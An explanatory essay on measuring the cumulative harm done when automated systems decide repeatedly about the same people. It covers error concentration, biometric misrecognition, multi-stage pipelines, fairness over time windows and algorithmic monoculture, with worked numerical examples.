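# Measuring cumulative harm when AI systems decide repeatedly about the same people

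## What per-decision metrics measure and what they leave out

Lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies use software to make decisions about people, many of whom apply more than once. A borrower applies for another loan, a job seeker sends out dozens of applications, and a family renews its claim for benefits. Cumulative harm is the total harm that a series of these decisions does to one person, including the effects of earlier decisions on later ones. The people who build and audit the software usually measure only how often its decisions are wrong across a whole batch, or how far approval and error rates differ between groups in that batch.

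Take an invented person, Dana, who earns little and lives in an American city. In one year she applies to forty employers, and screening software reads her résumé before any recruiter does. She asks three lenders for a car loan. A landlord runs an automated background check on her, a state agency's software works out whether she qualifies for food benefits, and several evenings a week she asks an AI assistant about forms and debts. None of this is unusual. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI*, an advocacy group's report that uses a broad definition of AI, puts the number of low-income Americans who face AI-related decisions at 73 million in Medicaid (public health insurance), 42 million in food benefits and 39.8 million in rental housing. The report counts 92 million low-income people in all. If those figures are right, at least 31 million people must appear under more than one of the three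 headings. (They are figures for exposure. They give no idea how many of the decisions were wrong.)

*Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) describes a plaintiff who alleges that software from Workday, a company that sells hiring systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Workday rejects claims of this kind. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case over its screening tools, the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Whether or not the plaintiff is right, his complaint is about more than 100 rejections of one person, and per-decision metrics were not designed to describe that.

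### The standard metrics

Imagine a lender that decides 20,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B, and suppose for now that somebody knows which loans the applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 7,200 | 5,400 |
| Would repay, refused | 800 | 600 |
| Would default, approved | 400 | 800 |
| Would default, refused | 1,600 | 3,200 |
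| All applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogue the common definitions of fairness in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Here, D = 1 means the loan is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay it, and S is the score used to make the decision.

- The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of good applications that the lender refuses. In group A it is 800 out of 8,000, or 10%.
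- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of bad applications that the lender approves. In group A it is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%.
- Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same approval rate, whatever the outcomes. Here it fails: the lender approves 76% of applications from A and 62% from B.
- Equal opportunity holds when good applications have the same chance of approval in both groups. Here it holds, at 90% in each.
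- Calibration within groups holds when the score can be read as a probability, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, in each group. Of every 100 applications with a score of 0.8, 80 would end in repayment, in A and in B alike.

Which error hurts the person being assessed depends on what counts as a "positive". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) points out that loan applicants worry about false negatives and lenders about false positives. In pretrial risk assessment, by contrast, a positive is usually a prediction of high risk, so a false positive can put someone in jail who would have committed no crime.

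The definitions also conflict. In the table the error rates are equal, but 95% of the approved applicants in A repay and only 87% of those in B. A public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, was about the same conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, answered that among defendants with the label, about the same proportion of each race were rearrested. Mitchell and colleagues review the proofs that, when groups differ in their underlying rates and prediction is imperfect, no tool can satisfy both sides. A great deal of research followed on which rate to equalise, and both camps took their rates from a single batch of assessments.

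In practice, a lender never sees the second row of the table, because an applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay it. This problem, known as selective labels, pushes auditors towards metrics that don't require outcomes. New York City requires one such metric for hiring software, the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one category of applicants divided by that of the most-selected category. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) acknowledges that it is convenient not to need true labels, but warns that equal ratios do not confirm unbiased treatment of individuals.

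### The decision as the unit

All of these are per-decision metrics, meaning rates computed over decisions regardless of whom they concern. The textbook notation makes this easy to miss. Mitchell and colleagues, following the field, number the people in a population from 1 to n and give each of them exactly one decision, so each row of the data represents both a person and a decision. Assuming one decision per person is harmless for one-off decisions but false for a lender whose customers return.

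The 20,000 applications above could come from very different populations. Perhaps 20,000 people applied once each, and the lender wrongly refused 1,400 of them. Perhaps 1,000 people applied twenty times each, 700 of them were creditworthy throughout, and the lender wrongly refused each of those 700 twice and approved them the other eighteen times. Or perhaps the same 1,000 people applied, and the lender refused 70 of the creditworthy people all twenty times and never wrongly refused the other 630. The counts in the table, and any rates calculated from them, would be the same in all three cases.

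A person-level metric, computed for each person over a run of decisions and then summarised, distinguishes these populations. The share of people the lender wrongly refused five or more times is zero with 20,000 single applicants, zero when the refusals fall evenly, and 7% when they fall on the same 70 people. To compute this share, the lender needs only a column identifying the applicant and a way to handle the missing outcomes.

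Official audits can omit whether several records belong to the same person. In the worked example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, a vendor provides records from several employers. The tool selected 667 of 1,390 male applicants and 555 of 1,181 female applicants, which gives selection rates of 48% and 47% and an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. A woman who applied to five of those employers might be counted once or five times among the 1,181, and the section doesn't require the auditor to state which. The 626 rejections of women could therefore have gone to 626 different women or to a much smaller number who were rejected repeatedly.

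According to Mitchell and colleagues, evaluations of this sort assume that decisions can be assessed separately, symmetrically and simultaneously. Separate assessment means that one decision does not affect the outcome of another. Their counterexample is a family in which refusing one member a loan damages another's ability to repay. With repeated decisions, the person affected may be the same applicant six months later. Symmetric assessment means that a refused loan for education weighs as much as a refused loan for a holiday home and, by the same logic, that a twentieth refusal weighs as much as a first. Simultaneous assessment means that the evaluator treats the decisions as one batch and ignores their order. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) describes most fairness notions as "one-shot".

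A metric that is more detailed or covers more time can still miss harm that accumulates for one person. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that picks out individual suspect decisions for human review. This is far more detailed than a selection rate, but the method considers each decision separately. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) models applicants over many steps and measures the gap between two group averages at each step. That gap could be zero at every step even if the same few people in each group were rejected every time.

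*FinA* (2023), a proposal for automated systems that act on several people at once, comes closer to measuring what per-decision metrics leave out. It adds up the adverse effects on each person over a set horizon, giving more weight to recent ones, and steers the system's next action away from people with high totals. The choice of horizon matters because, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes, an algorithm can satisfy a fairness condition up to the last decision anyone checks and be biased afterward. A figure for cumulative harm therefore means little unless it is reported with the period or number of decisions it covers.

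### Four routes by which harm builds up

The simplest way harm accumulates is by addition. If screening software wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applications and Dana is suitable for all forty jobs she applies for, she can expect four wrongful rejections, while a suitable person who applies once can expect 0.1. This holds even if the software is no more likely to wrongly reject Dana than any other suitable applicant, and even if no rejection influences the next.

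Concentration, by contrast, means that errors fall repeatedly on the same people, like the 70 borrowers above. This can happen when the same software repeatedly reads the same misleading record. If it misreads a gap in Dana's work history in March, it will misread it again in October. Her total can then be far above the average even though the error rate across all applicants is low.

An audit of one system also misses rejection by many deciders at once. A single mistaken refusal seems tolerable largely because an applicant can normally try another employer. That remedy weakens if the next employer uses the same screening tool, and it disappears in a systemic failure, where every decider the person faces rejects or fails them. Narayanan (2025) makes a related complaint in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* about automated personality tests and video interviews. Employers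 use them mostly for retail, call-centre and similar jobs, so whatever harm they do falls on lower-income people, and fairness definitions miss it because they tend to cover only a single system.

The last route is feedback, in which a decision changes the person or the data used for the next decision. In Suresh and Guttag's example, managers record more mistakes at the factory sites they watch more closely, and those records then seem to justify watching the same sites even more closely. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of a decision changing the person. A loan may pay for training that leads to a raise, or become a debt that leaves the borrower worse off.

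Repeated refusals can have several causes at once, and a count of refusals cannot separate them. A hundred refusals of one applicant might reflect a hard labour market and many applications. They might also come from one misread résumé, one vendor's tool used by many firms, or a spell of unemployment that lengthens with each refusal and deters the next employer. Some people also have lasting characteristics that lower their chances in every round, which can look just like cumulative disadvantage, where an early loss makes later losses more likely or larger.

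### Repetition can also help

Additional decisions can reduce harm. If two lenders make their errors independently, the second will often approve a borrower whom the first wrongly refused. An appeal is also a repeated decision, and Narayanan lists the lack of appeals and similar protections among the main reasons algorithmic harms persist. For instance, people accused of welfare fraud based on flawed data have often had no way to contest the accusation.

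Institutions sometimes limit how long a past event counts against someone. Mitchell and colleagues note that bankruptcies drop off American credit reports after seven or ten years, depending on the type, and that recent updates to one pretrial risk tool stop counting missed court dates against a defendant after a set period. Being refused a loan can also protect an applicant, since a borrower who cannot repay may end up with a worse credit score. An evaluator therefore has to measure whether a given series of decisions leaves a person worse off, rather than assume it does.

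### Harm compared with what

Harm here means lost opportunity, money, liberty or wellbeing. Researchers often distinguish allocative harm, where someone goes without a job or a loan, from representational harm, where a system stigmatises or stereotypes people. Suresh and Guttag remark that allocative harm gets more attention partly because it can be measured. Different kinds of harm can't simply be added together, because there is no agreed way to weigh a week in jail against a lost deposit on a flat. Even within one kind, a count of errors can mislead, because a false positive rate gives a wrongful night in a cell the same weight as a wrongful year. Narayanan points to a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention does grave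 harm.

An evaluator must also decide which refusals to count. Valdrighi and colleagues measure the harm to an applicant in two ways, one that counts every refusal and one that counts a refusal only when the applicant would have repaid. Both are defensible, and the reason for counting every refusal is that a loan applicant who would have defaulted still goes without the money.

Every measure needs a baseline. Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018), in *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue for judging algorithms by their foreseeable effects on people's wellbeing, estimated counterfactually, by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose screening software rejects thirty of Dana's forty applications, flawless screening would have rejected eighteen, and recruiters working by hand would have rejected twenty-five. The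 software has then rejected her thirty more times than no screening would have, twelve more than flawless screening, and five more than the recruiters it replaced. All three figures are correct, but an employer will probably quote the five and a plaintiff the twelve.

When someone faces a series of decisions, the baseline has to cover the whole series. If flawless screening had passed Dana's third application and that employer had hired her in February, she would not have sent the other thirty-seven. Comparing her forty actual decisions with forty flawless ones therefore gives the wrong answer, because most of the forty would never have been made.

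## Counting harm over many decisions about one person

Take a system that gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and suppose that everyone runs the same risk each time and that one error has no effect on the next. If p is the error rate and n is the number of decisions about a person, the chance of getting through all of them without an error is (1 − p)^n. The chance of suffering at least one error is therefore

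1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one error is 5% for one decision, 23% for five, just over half for fourteen and 64% for twenty. So most people who deal with the system regularly will eventually experience an error, even though it is right nineteen times out of twenty.

Under the same assumptions, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly k errors is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k decisions out of n. Over twenty decisions, the average is one error per person. About 36% of people have no errors, 38% have one, 19% have two, and only 0.26% have five or more.

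### The same error rate, concentrated

The risk of error probably differs from person to person. Some people have thin credit files or share a name with someone who has a criminal record. Suppose 4% of people face an error rate of 80% and everyone else faces 1.875%. The average is still 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 5%.

Over twenty decisions about each of 10,000 people, both arrangements produce about 10,000 errors. When the risk is spread evenly, about 6,400 people suffer at least one error and 26 suffer five or more. When it is concentrated, about 3,400 people suffer at least one and 400 suffer five or more. Those 400 are the people with the 80% error rate, and they receive about 6,400 of the errors, or about sixteen each.

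Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is the correlation between errors in any two decisions about the same person. If person i has error rate p_i, and μ is the average of those rates, then

ρ = Var(p_i) / (μ(1 − μ))

ρ is 0 when everyone has the same error rate, and 1 when the system is always wrong about some people and never wrong about the rest. In the concentrated example, the variance is 0.04 × 0.75² + 0.96 × 0.03125² = 0.0234, and dividing by 0.0475 gives a ρ of about 0.49. ρ is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that one decision is wrong given that another decision about the same person was wrong, which equals μ + ρ(1 − μ). That chance is 5% with even risk and 52% with concentrated risk.

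An auditor can distinguish even risk from concentrated risk with only two decisions per person. If the risk is even, 0.25% of people should have errors in both decisions, compared with 2.6% in the concentrated example. A high ρ also means that twenty decisions about one person carry much less information than twenty decisions about twenty people, which affects how large a study has to be. An auditor can't determine the cause from the correlation or from a simple count of refusals.

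A model with only two error rates is crude. The beta-binomial model lets the rate vary continuously. It draws each person's error rate, p_i, from a beta distribution, which has parameters α and β and can take many shapes between 0 and 1. That person's number of errors then follows the binomial formula. The average error rate is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). An analyst who has estimated both can solve for α and β, then calculate the expected share of people who suffer any given number of errors.

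| Arrangement (average error rate 5%, twenty decisions) | ρ | At least one error | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 0 | 64% | 0.26% |
| Beta-binomial, weak clustering | 0.05 | 51% | 2.8% |
| Two error rates, 80% and 1.875% | 0.49 | 34% | 4.0% |
| Beta-binomial, strong clustering | 0.49 | 17% | 7.6% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes five or more errors about eleven times as common. The shares also depend on how the model distributes risk across people. The bottom two rows have the same average and the same ρ, but their shares differ by a factor of about two because the beta distribution puts some people at every level of risk, while the two-rate example has only two levels. An evaluator with enough data should therefore report the counts themselves instead of relying on ρ.

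The two patterns can also occur in different demographic groups. In this example, everyone in groups A and B is creditworthy and applies for twenty loans, so every error is a wrongful refusal. The risk of error is spread evenly across people in A but concentrated on some people in B. Both groups have a false negative rate of 5%, which satisfies equal opportunity, and an approval rate of 95%, which satisfies demographic parity. But B has about fifteen times as many people with five or more wrongful refusals as A.

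Whether B is worse off depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If every refusal does the same damage, the two groups suffer equally. If a person's harm grows with the square of the number of refusals, B's total is about 5.6 times A's. If the first error does nearly all the damage, as a false fraud marker on a permanent file might, A is worse off, because nearly twice as many of its members suffer at least one error. Error-rate parity can't show which group is worse off, and neither can a count of people above some threshold, unless there is a reason for choosing that threshold.

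### People whom biometric systems keep misrecognising

Some of the earliest evidence that errors concentrate on particular people comes from voice recognition. A system that verifies identity compares a new recording with a stored one and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough, so it can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. In *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) analysed results from that year's speaker recognition evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They attributed part of the variation in performance to some speakers being inherently easier to recognise than others, which they said researchers often acknowledged but seldom analysed.

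The slides for *hunting for wolves in speaker recognition* (2010) use the animals to name types of speaker, defined by the errors they cause. Goats are people the system often fails to recognise. Lambs are people others can easily pass for, and wolves are people who easily pass for others. Sheep, the default type, cause little trouble. A goat who phones a bank that uses voice verification can expect a rejection this week and probably another next week, because the voice and the software are the same.

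Researchers later applied the idea to faces. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) uses the original types and four newer ones, including "worms", who are both hard to recognise and easy to imitate and so are exposed to both kinds of error. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) describes how a lamb whom nobody is looking for could match someone on a border watchlist, set off a false alert and end up filing a complaint to get it corrected. The study simulated its watchlists from face databases, so it doesn't show how many real travellers this happens to. Someone who crosses the border every month would have the same resemblance at each crossing.

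The labelling makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to the person. *Watchlist Risk Assessment* labelled people by ranking their scores and taking the most extreme 2.5%. Any ranking has a bottom 2.5%, even one produced by chance, so the label alone does not show that a person will do badly next time. Only fresh recordings or photographs of the same people can show that. The study describes the phenomenon as unstable and dependent on many factors. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), which tested iris images from the University of Bath, found that the boundaries between the types were blurred and shifting, and that a person's type depended on the recognition system's settings as well as on the person.

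That is a good objection to the idea that some people are simply unrecognisable. It helps less if someone has to use one particular system, because the settings usually stay the same between visits. Whether errors concentrate on someone probably depends on both the person and the system, so a second system can sometimes reduce the concentration. According to *Watchlist Risk Assessment*, each biometric produces its own set of goats and lambs, so a traveller whose face causes errors may have no trouble with a fingerprint.

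### Equal expected harm, differently spread

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue in *Quantifying Harm* that adding up expected harm to get a single figure for a whole population can give inappropriate answers. If p_i is the chance that person i suffers one unit of harm, the total is p_1 + … + p_n. They compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Both total one unit. They cite psychological research, including Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), which suggests that people find it especially troubling to concentrate all the risk on one victim. They also imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. In one case chance picks the 1,000, and in the other they all come from a single identifiable population, such as poor African Americans.

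Repetition weakens the objection that somebody gets hurt either way, and that the victim of a lottery is no better off than a victim whom everyone could name beforehand. The objection has some force for a single decision, but over many decisions the two policies differ in how much harm each person suffers, as well as in the chances beforehand. Suppose a system harms one of a thousand people in each of twenty rounds. If it harms the same person every time, that person suffers twenty units of harm and the other 999 suffer none. If a new lottery picks the victim in each round, about twenty people suffer one unit each. Anyone who thinks that twenty refusals in one life are worse than one refusal in each of twenty lives has a reason to prefer the lottery, whatever they think about fair chances.

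Concentrated errors do have some advantages, because fewer people are harmed and those people are easier to help. In the earlier example, correcting 400 files would remove 64% of the errors. No comparable fix exists when errors are spread evenly across everyone.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal, from a team led by Hoda Heidari, to capture the moral difference by replacing each probability with a weight before adding, which gives w(p_1) + … + w(p_n). The weights come from research on how people perceive risk, and the proposal uses a function that exaggerates small probabilities and plays down larger ones. This works well for the examples the team chose but runs into a problem in the case of the single victim. If people treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as if it were 1 in 100, spreading the harm over 1,000 people scores 10 and certain harm to one person scores 1. The lottery then counts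 as ten times worse, the opposite of the intuition the formula was meant to explain. If people round tiny risks down to nothing, the lottery scores 0, as if it were harmless. Beckers and colleagues accept that people do both, depending on the case. Probability weighting may therefore predict which policies people will tolerate, but it is unreliable for judging which policies wrong somebody.

The benchmark for harm matters more when decisions repeat. Beckers and colleagues define the harm an action does to a person as the shortfall between the actual outcome and a benchmark. The benchmark is either a default level of wellbeing or the level the person would have had under the alternative, whichever is lower. In their example, a patient can take medication, which keeps her wellbeing stable at 0.5, or have surgery, which restores it to 1 but kills her with a small probability p. If the default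 is full health, the medication does 0.5 units of harm and the surgery does an expected p, so the surgery does less. If she has lived with the medication for years and the default is now 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery does an expected 0.5p.

The shift in the default is reasonable in the medical case, but it could badly distort a running total by leaving out most of the harm that lasts. Suppose a borrower loses access to credit, and her wellbeing drops from 1 to 0.5 for a year when it would otherwise have stayed at 1. Measured each month against a default of 1, the harm adds up to six units. If the default falls to 0.5 after the first month because she is used to her situation by then, the total is half a unit.

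### Decisions in sequence

Many people also face a sequence of different decisions, in which each stage determines who reaches the next. Imagine 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. At each of three stages (résumé screening, a recorded interview and a final interview), 50% of the remaining applicants from A and 40% of those from B pass. The numbers fall to 500 and 400, then 250 and 160, then 125 and 64. B's pass rate is 0.8 times A's at every stage, which just satisfies the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in American employment practice. Over the whole process, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. If a different vendor ran each stage, all three could pass an audit while the employer hired people from B at about half the rate of people from A.

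*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) works out when fairness multiplies in this way for qualified candidates. It adds a factor to equal opportunity, calling a stage "(1 + ε)-equal opportunity" if qualified members of the minority are at least 1 + ε times as likely to pass it as qualified members of the majority. If one stage has a factor of 1 + ε and the next has 1 + δ, the whole pipeline has a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ).

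In their toy example, a company interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants belong to the majority and ten to the minority, with equal shares qualified. If either stage triples the minority's relative chances and the other is neutral, the company can expect to hire 0.5 minority candidates. If the interview stage triples their relative chances and the hiring stage cuts them to a third, the expected number is 0.2, the same as with no adjustment, but someone who audited only the interviews would report a strong preference for the minority.

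The multiplication depends on an assumption that Bower and colleagues themselves call troublesome. The first stage has to be fair with respect to who is qualified for the job, but employers usually screen for a good résumé. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who could do the job well. In A, 90 of them have a good résumé, but in B only 60 do, because fewer had anyone to advise them on writing one. The employer interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires every capable person it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet the employer hires 90% of the capable people in A and 60% of those in B. A later stage often can't correct the disparity. If only one or two minority candidates reach the interview, the employer can hire at most one or two.

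Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, ask more generally when decisions that are fair alone make a fair system together. They mostly use individual fairness, which requires that two people's chances of a good outcome differ by no more than the people themselves differ in the respects that matter for the task. They prove that when different tasks compete for the same person, fair components can make an unfair system under any rule for settling the competition. For example, a website might have one advertising slot and two users who are equally suited to a job. The employer bids for each of them half the time. A seller of household goods bids for one user 80% of the time and for the other 20%, because the first is more likely to buy, and it outbids the employer whenever both bid. The likelier buyer then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the other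 user sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), even though each advertiser treats both users fairly by its own standard.

As a remedy, they also propose choosing a task at random first and then running only that task's decision rule. If each task is equally likely to be chosen, both users would see the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the slot would stay empty more often.

Their other main result applies to repeated attempts at the same goal, where one success is enough. Suppose two students have qualification scores of 0.2 and 0.1, and each college independently admits them with those probabilities. The ten-point gap is fair for a single application. After five applications, the chances of at least one offer are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points. After fifty, the gap is half a point. The system is therefore unfair over the number of applications people actually make, although it would be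 fair if they could apply forever. Dwork and Ilvento also identify some safe cases. If everybody already has at least an even chance of one success, adding another fair decider that gives everybody at least an even chance keeps the system fair, but the students with the poorest prospects don't meet that condition.

In another example from the paper, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and the other half are certain of approval. A's average is also 75%, so parity holds for one application. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of B get at least one approval but only 87.5% of A do, because A's refusals are concentrated in the same half of the group.

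Dwork and Ilvento treat this failure of parity as something of a technicality, because the gap between any two people has not grown and making the groups match would mean ignoring real differences in qualification within A. That is fair if the differences are real. But if the people with the 50% chance are just as qualified as everyone else and the system is misjudging them, the second application has exposed a harm that a single round of decisions could not. The figures are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information about the people themselves.

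Group averages can also hide a burden on a subgroup. In the advertising example, suppose an employer notices that too few women see its job advertisements and raises its bids for all women. It may win more slots among women who aren't mothers but still be outbid for every new mother by the household-goods seller, which values them most. The overall figures for men and women then match, while new mothers keep missing the advertisements month after month. The employer may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this gap.

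### Choosing the window

Every figure so far depends on the window, the stretch of time or number of decisions over which the evaluator adds up harm. With a window of four decisions, the evaluator can count at most four errors per person. The window also determines which earlier and later decisions are compared, and researchers have chosen it in quite different ways.

Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, ask whether a decision should be fair compared with later decisions or only with earlier ones. Under what they call fairness-across-time, similar people must get similar treatment whenever they apply. Under fairness-in-hindsight, a person must get at least roughly what similar people got before. Written out, the decision x_t for a person with characteristics c_t must satisfy

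x_t ≥ x_s − K·d(c_t, c_s) for every earlier time s

where d measures how different the two people are and K sets how much difference in treatment a given difference between people can justify. If a bank lends one applicant $5,000 in January and a very similar applicant $20,000 in June, it has been fair in hindsight but not across time. In the reverse order it would have failed both tests.

The weaker rule, fairness-in-hindsight, is more practical for a bank that enters a new market and doesn't yet know which applicants will repay. Under fairness-across-time, the bank would have to repeat its first guesses forever, so its losses compared with the best fair policy would grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Under fairness-in-hindsight, it can start with small loans for everyone and raise them once it has learned more. Gupta and Kamble prove that under certain conditions the losses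 then grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Small loans can be a slow way to learn, though, because few people default on them. Early applicants also get less than later applicants who are just like them, and the rule never requires the bank to make up the difference. It only guarantees that an applicant who returns unchanged will get no less than before.

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) studies rankings of people or their listings on sites such as those for jobs and lodging, where users give most of their attention to whoever comes first. If two people are equally relevant, one still has to be ranked lower, so no single ranking can be fair to both. Biega and colleagues therefore use amortised fairness, which requires the total attention each person receives over a series of rankings to be proportional to their total relevance. They measure unfairness as Σ|A_i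 − R_i|, where A_i is the total attention person i has received and R_i is their total relevance.

With 100 equally relevant people and all the attention going to the top place, a ranking that never changes adds 1.98 to this measure each time, or 198 after a hundred rankings. If the site rotates the top place, the measure returns to zero at the hundredth ranking. Halfway through the rotation it is 50, because only half the people have had a turn. In tests with Airbnb listings, unfairness under the methods that rotated freely came close to zero once per full cycle. A full cycle takes one ranking per listing, or 1,728 rankings for Geneva and 3,944 for Boston. A Boston host near the end of the queue would wait through thousands of searches for a turn at the top.

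Biega and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also ignores how unfairness is distributed among individuals. One host who is short by ten units counts the same as ten hosts who are each short by one. The approach also assumes that a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. That seems plausible for exposure on a website, at least for hosts who can wait. The assumption makes no sense for a night in jail, and little sense for a benefit payment that arrives after an eviction.

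In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) show why timing matters with an example in which two countries share 80,000 doses of vaccine. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B gets none for two months. They distinguish long-term fairness, which is checked only at the end, from periodic fairness, checked at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, checked after every step. The first plan is fair by the long-term standard but unfair if checked monthly. They also define "bounded" fairness, which is checked when particular events occur, such as the delivery of each million doses.

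Decisions can also be fair in every period but unfair overall. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a case. Suppose a lender decides 100 applications a quarter. In the first quarter it gets 99 from group B and one from group A, and it refuses them all. In the second it gets 99 from A and one from B, and it approves them all. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter, so a regulator who looked at quarterly reports would find nothing wrong. Over the half-year, however, the lender has approved 99% of applications from A and 1% of those from B.

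Cano and colleagues propose a fairness shield, a separate program that checks a system's decisions and overrules some of them to keep the gap between groups within a limit. One version guarantees bounded-horizon fairness, meaning that the gap is within the limit after a fixed number of decisions. Other versions aim for periodic fairness, meaning that the gap over all decisions so far is within the limit at the end of every period. A shield that starts afresh each period fails in the quarterly example. One solution is to control each group's approval rate as well as the gap. If both rates stay between, say, 45% and 55% in every quarter, they also stay in that range over any number of quarters, so the gap can never exceed ten percentage points. Such a rule would forbid the lender's switch from approving nobody to approving everybody. Another solution is to recompute the shield each period using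 the whole history. In simulations with ten periods of 50 decisions, this kept approval rates within the limit in every run, while the shield that started afresh did so in about 96% of runs.

In the tests in *Fairness Shields*, classifiers without a shield broke the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases over 100 decisions, and the limit on equal opportunity in 65% of cases over 75 decisions. This happened even though most of the training methods were designed to produce fair classifiers. Some of these violations are due to chance, because the window is short. If two groups of fifty applicants each have a 50% probability of approval, their approval rates will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time. A shield removes such gaps by changing the outcome for whoever applies when the gap is close to the limit. The method in *Fairness Shields* is designed to keep these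 interventions few, but some people still get a different decision because of when they applied. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) criticises existing shields for switching abruptly between full intervention and none, and for giving no long-term guarantee.

Two groups can also have equal acceptance rates over a long window because errors in one period cancel errors in another. Suppose two groups always send equal numbers of applicants. A system accepts 50% of one group and 35% of the other in its first 1,000 decisions, then 50% and 65% in the next 1,000. Both groups end up at 50% overall, but the later decisions offset the earlier ones for individuals only if the same people apply again. Someone who is refused in the first 1,000 decisions and never reapplies doesn't benefit when the system accepts someone else later.

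Discounting gives older outcomes less weight, which is a compromise between judging only the present and counting the whole past in full. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) argues for it partly on computational grounds, since a system that has to consider its complete history quickly becomes too complex to train. *FinA* also discounts older outcomes in its running totals of adverse effects. If each month's weight is 0.9 times that of the month after, a refusal from a year ago counts for 0.28 of a refusal today. Discounting seems right for harms that fade, but at this rate the total from monthly refusals can never exceed 10, however long they continue. Someone refused every month for two years scores 9.2, and someone refused every month for five years scores just under 10.

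## When many organisations use the same model to judge the same person

Applying elsewhere helps a rejected person less when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that are merely similar because they share training data or an underlying model. They fear what they call outcome homogenization, where particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with.

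Some markets already look concentrated. Bommasani and colleagues note that by 2021 about 700 companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor of hiring software, HireVue. Human recruiters share prejudices too, but some firms are more biased than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a field study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met bias at one firm might avoid it at many others.

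### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization by comparing how often every decision-maker fails the same person with how often this would happen if their failures were independent. With k decision-makers whose failure rates are f_1 to f_k,

H = P(all k fail the same person) / (f_1 × f_2 × … × f_k)

H is 1 when failures are independent and above 1 when they overlap more than independent failures would. Suppose three employers each consider the same 1,000 suitable applicants, and each wrongly rejects 200 of them.

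| Whom the employers reject | Applicants rejected by all three | H |
|---|---|---|
| A different 200 each time | 0 | 0 |
| 200 each, independently | 8 | 1 |
| Partly the same people | 60 | 7.5 |
| The same 200 | 200 | 25 |

An audit of any one employer would find a false negative rate of 20% in all four cases.

H has to be read alongside the share of people whom every organisation fails, because H can be very high when only a handful of people are affected. If three employers each have error rate f, the maximum H is 1/f², which is 25 at an error rate of 20% but 2,500 at 2%. H also depends on what counts as a failure. If an evaluator counts every rejection, three employers who independently and correctly turn down the same unqualified applicant will push H above 1.

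### Shared parts and shared mistakes

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises H, using records of 1,000 German loans and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. From the census data they built three models, which predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They trained the three models either on the same people's records or on separate random samples. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although the error rates were almost identical. In some runs, however, separate samples produced just as much overlap. In the census tests H stayed near 1 for racial groups and was higher for individuals, so a check by race would have missed most of the clustering.

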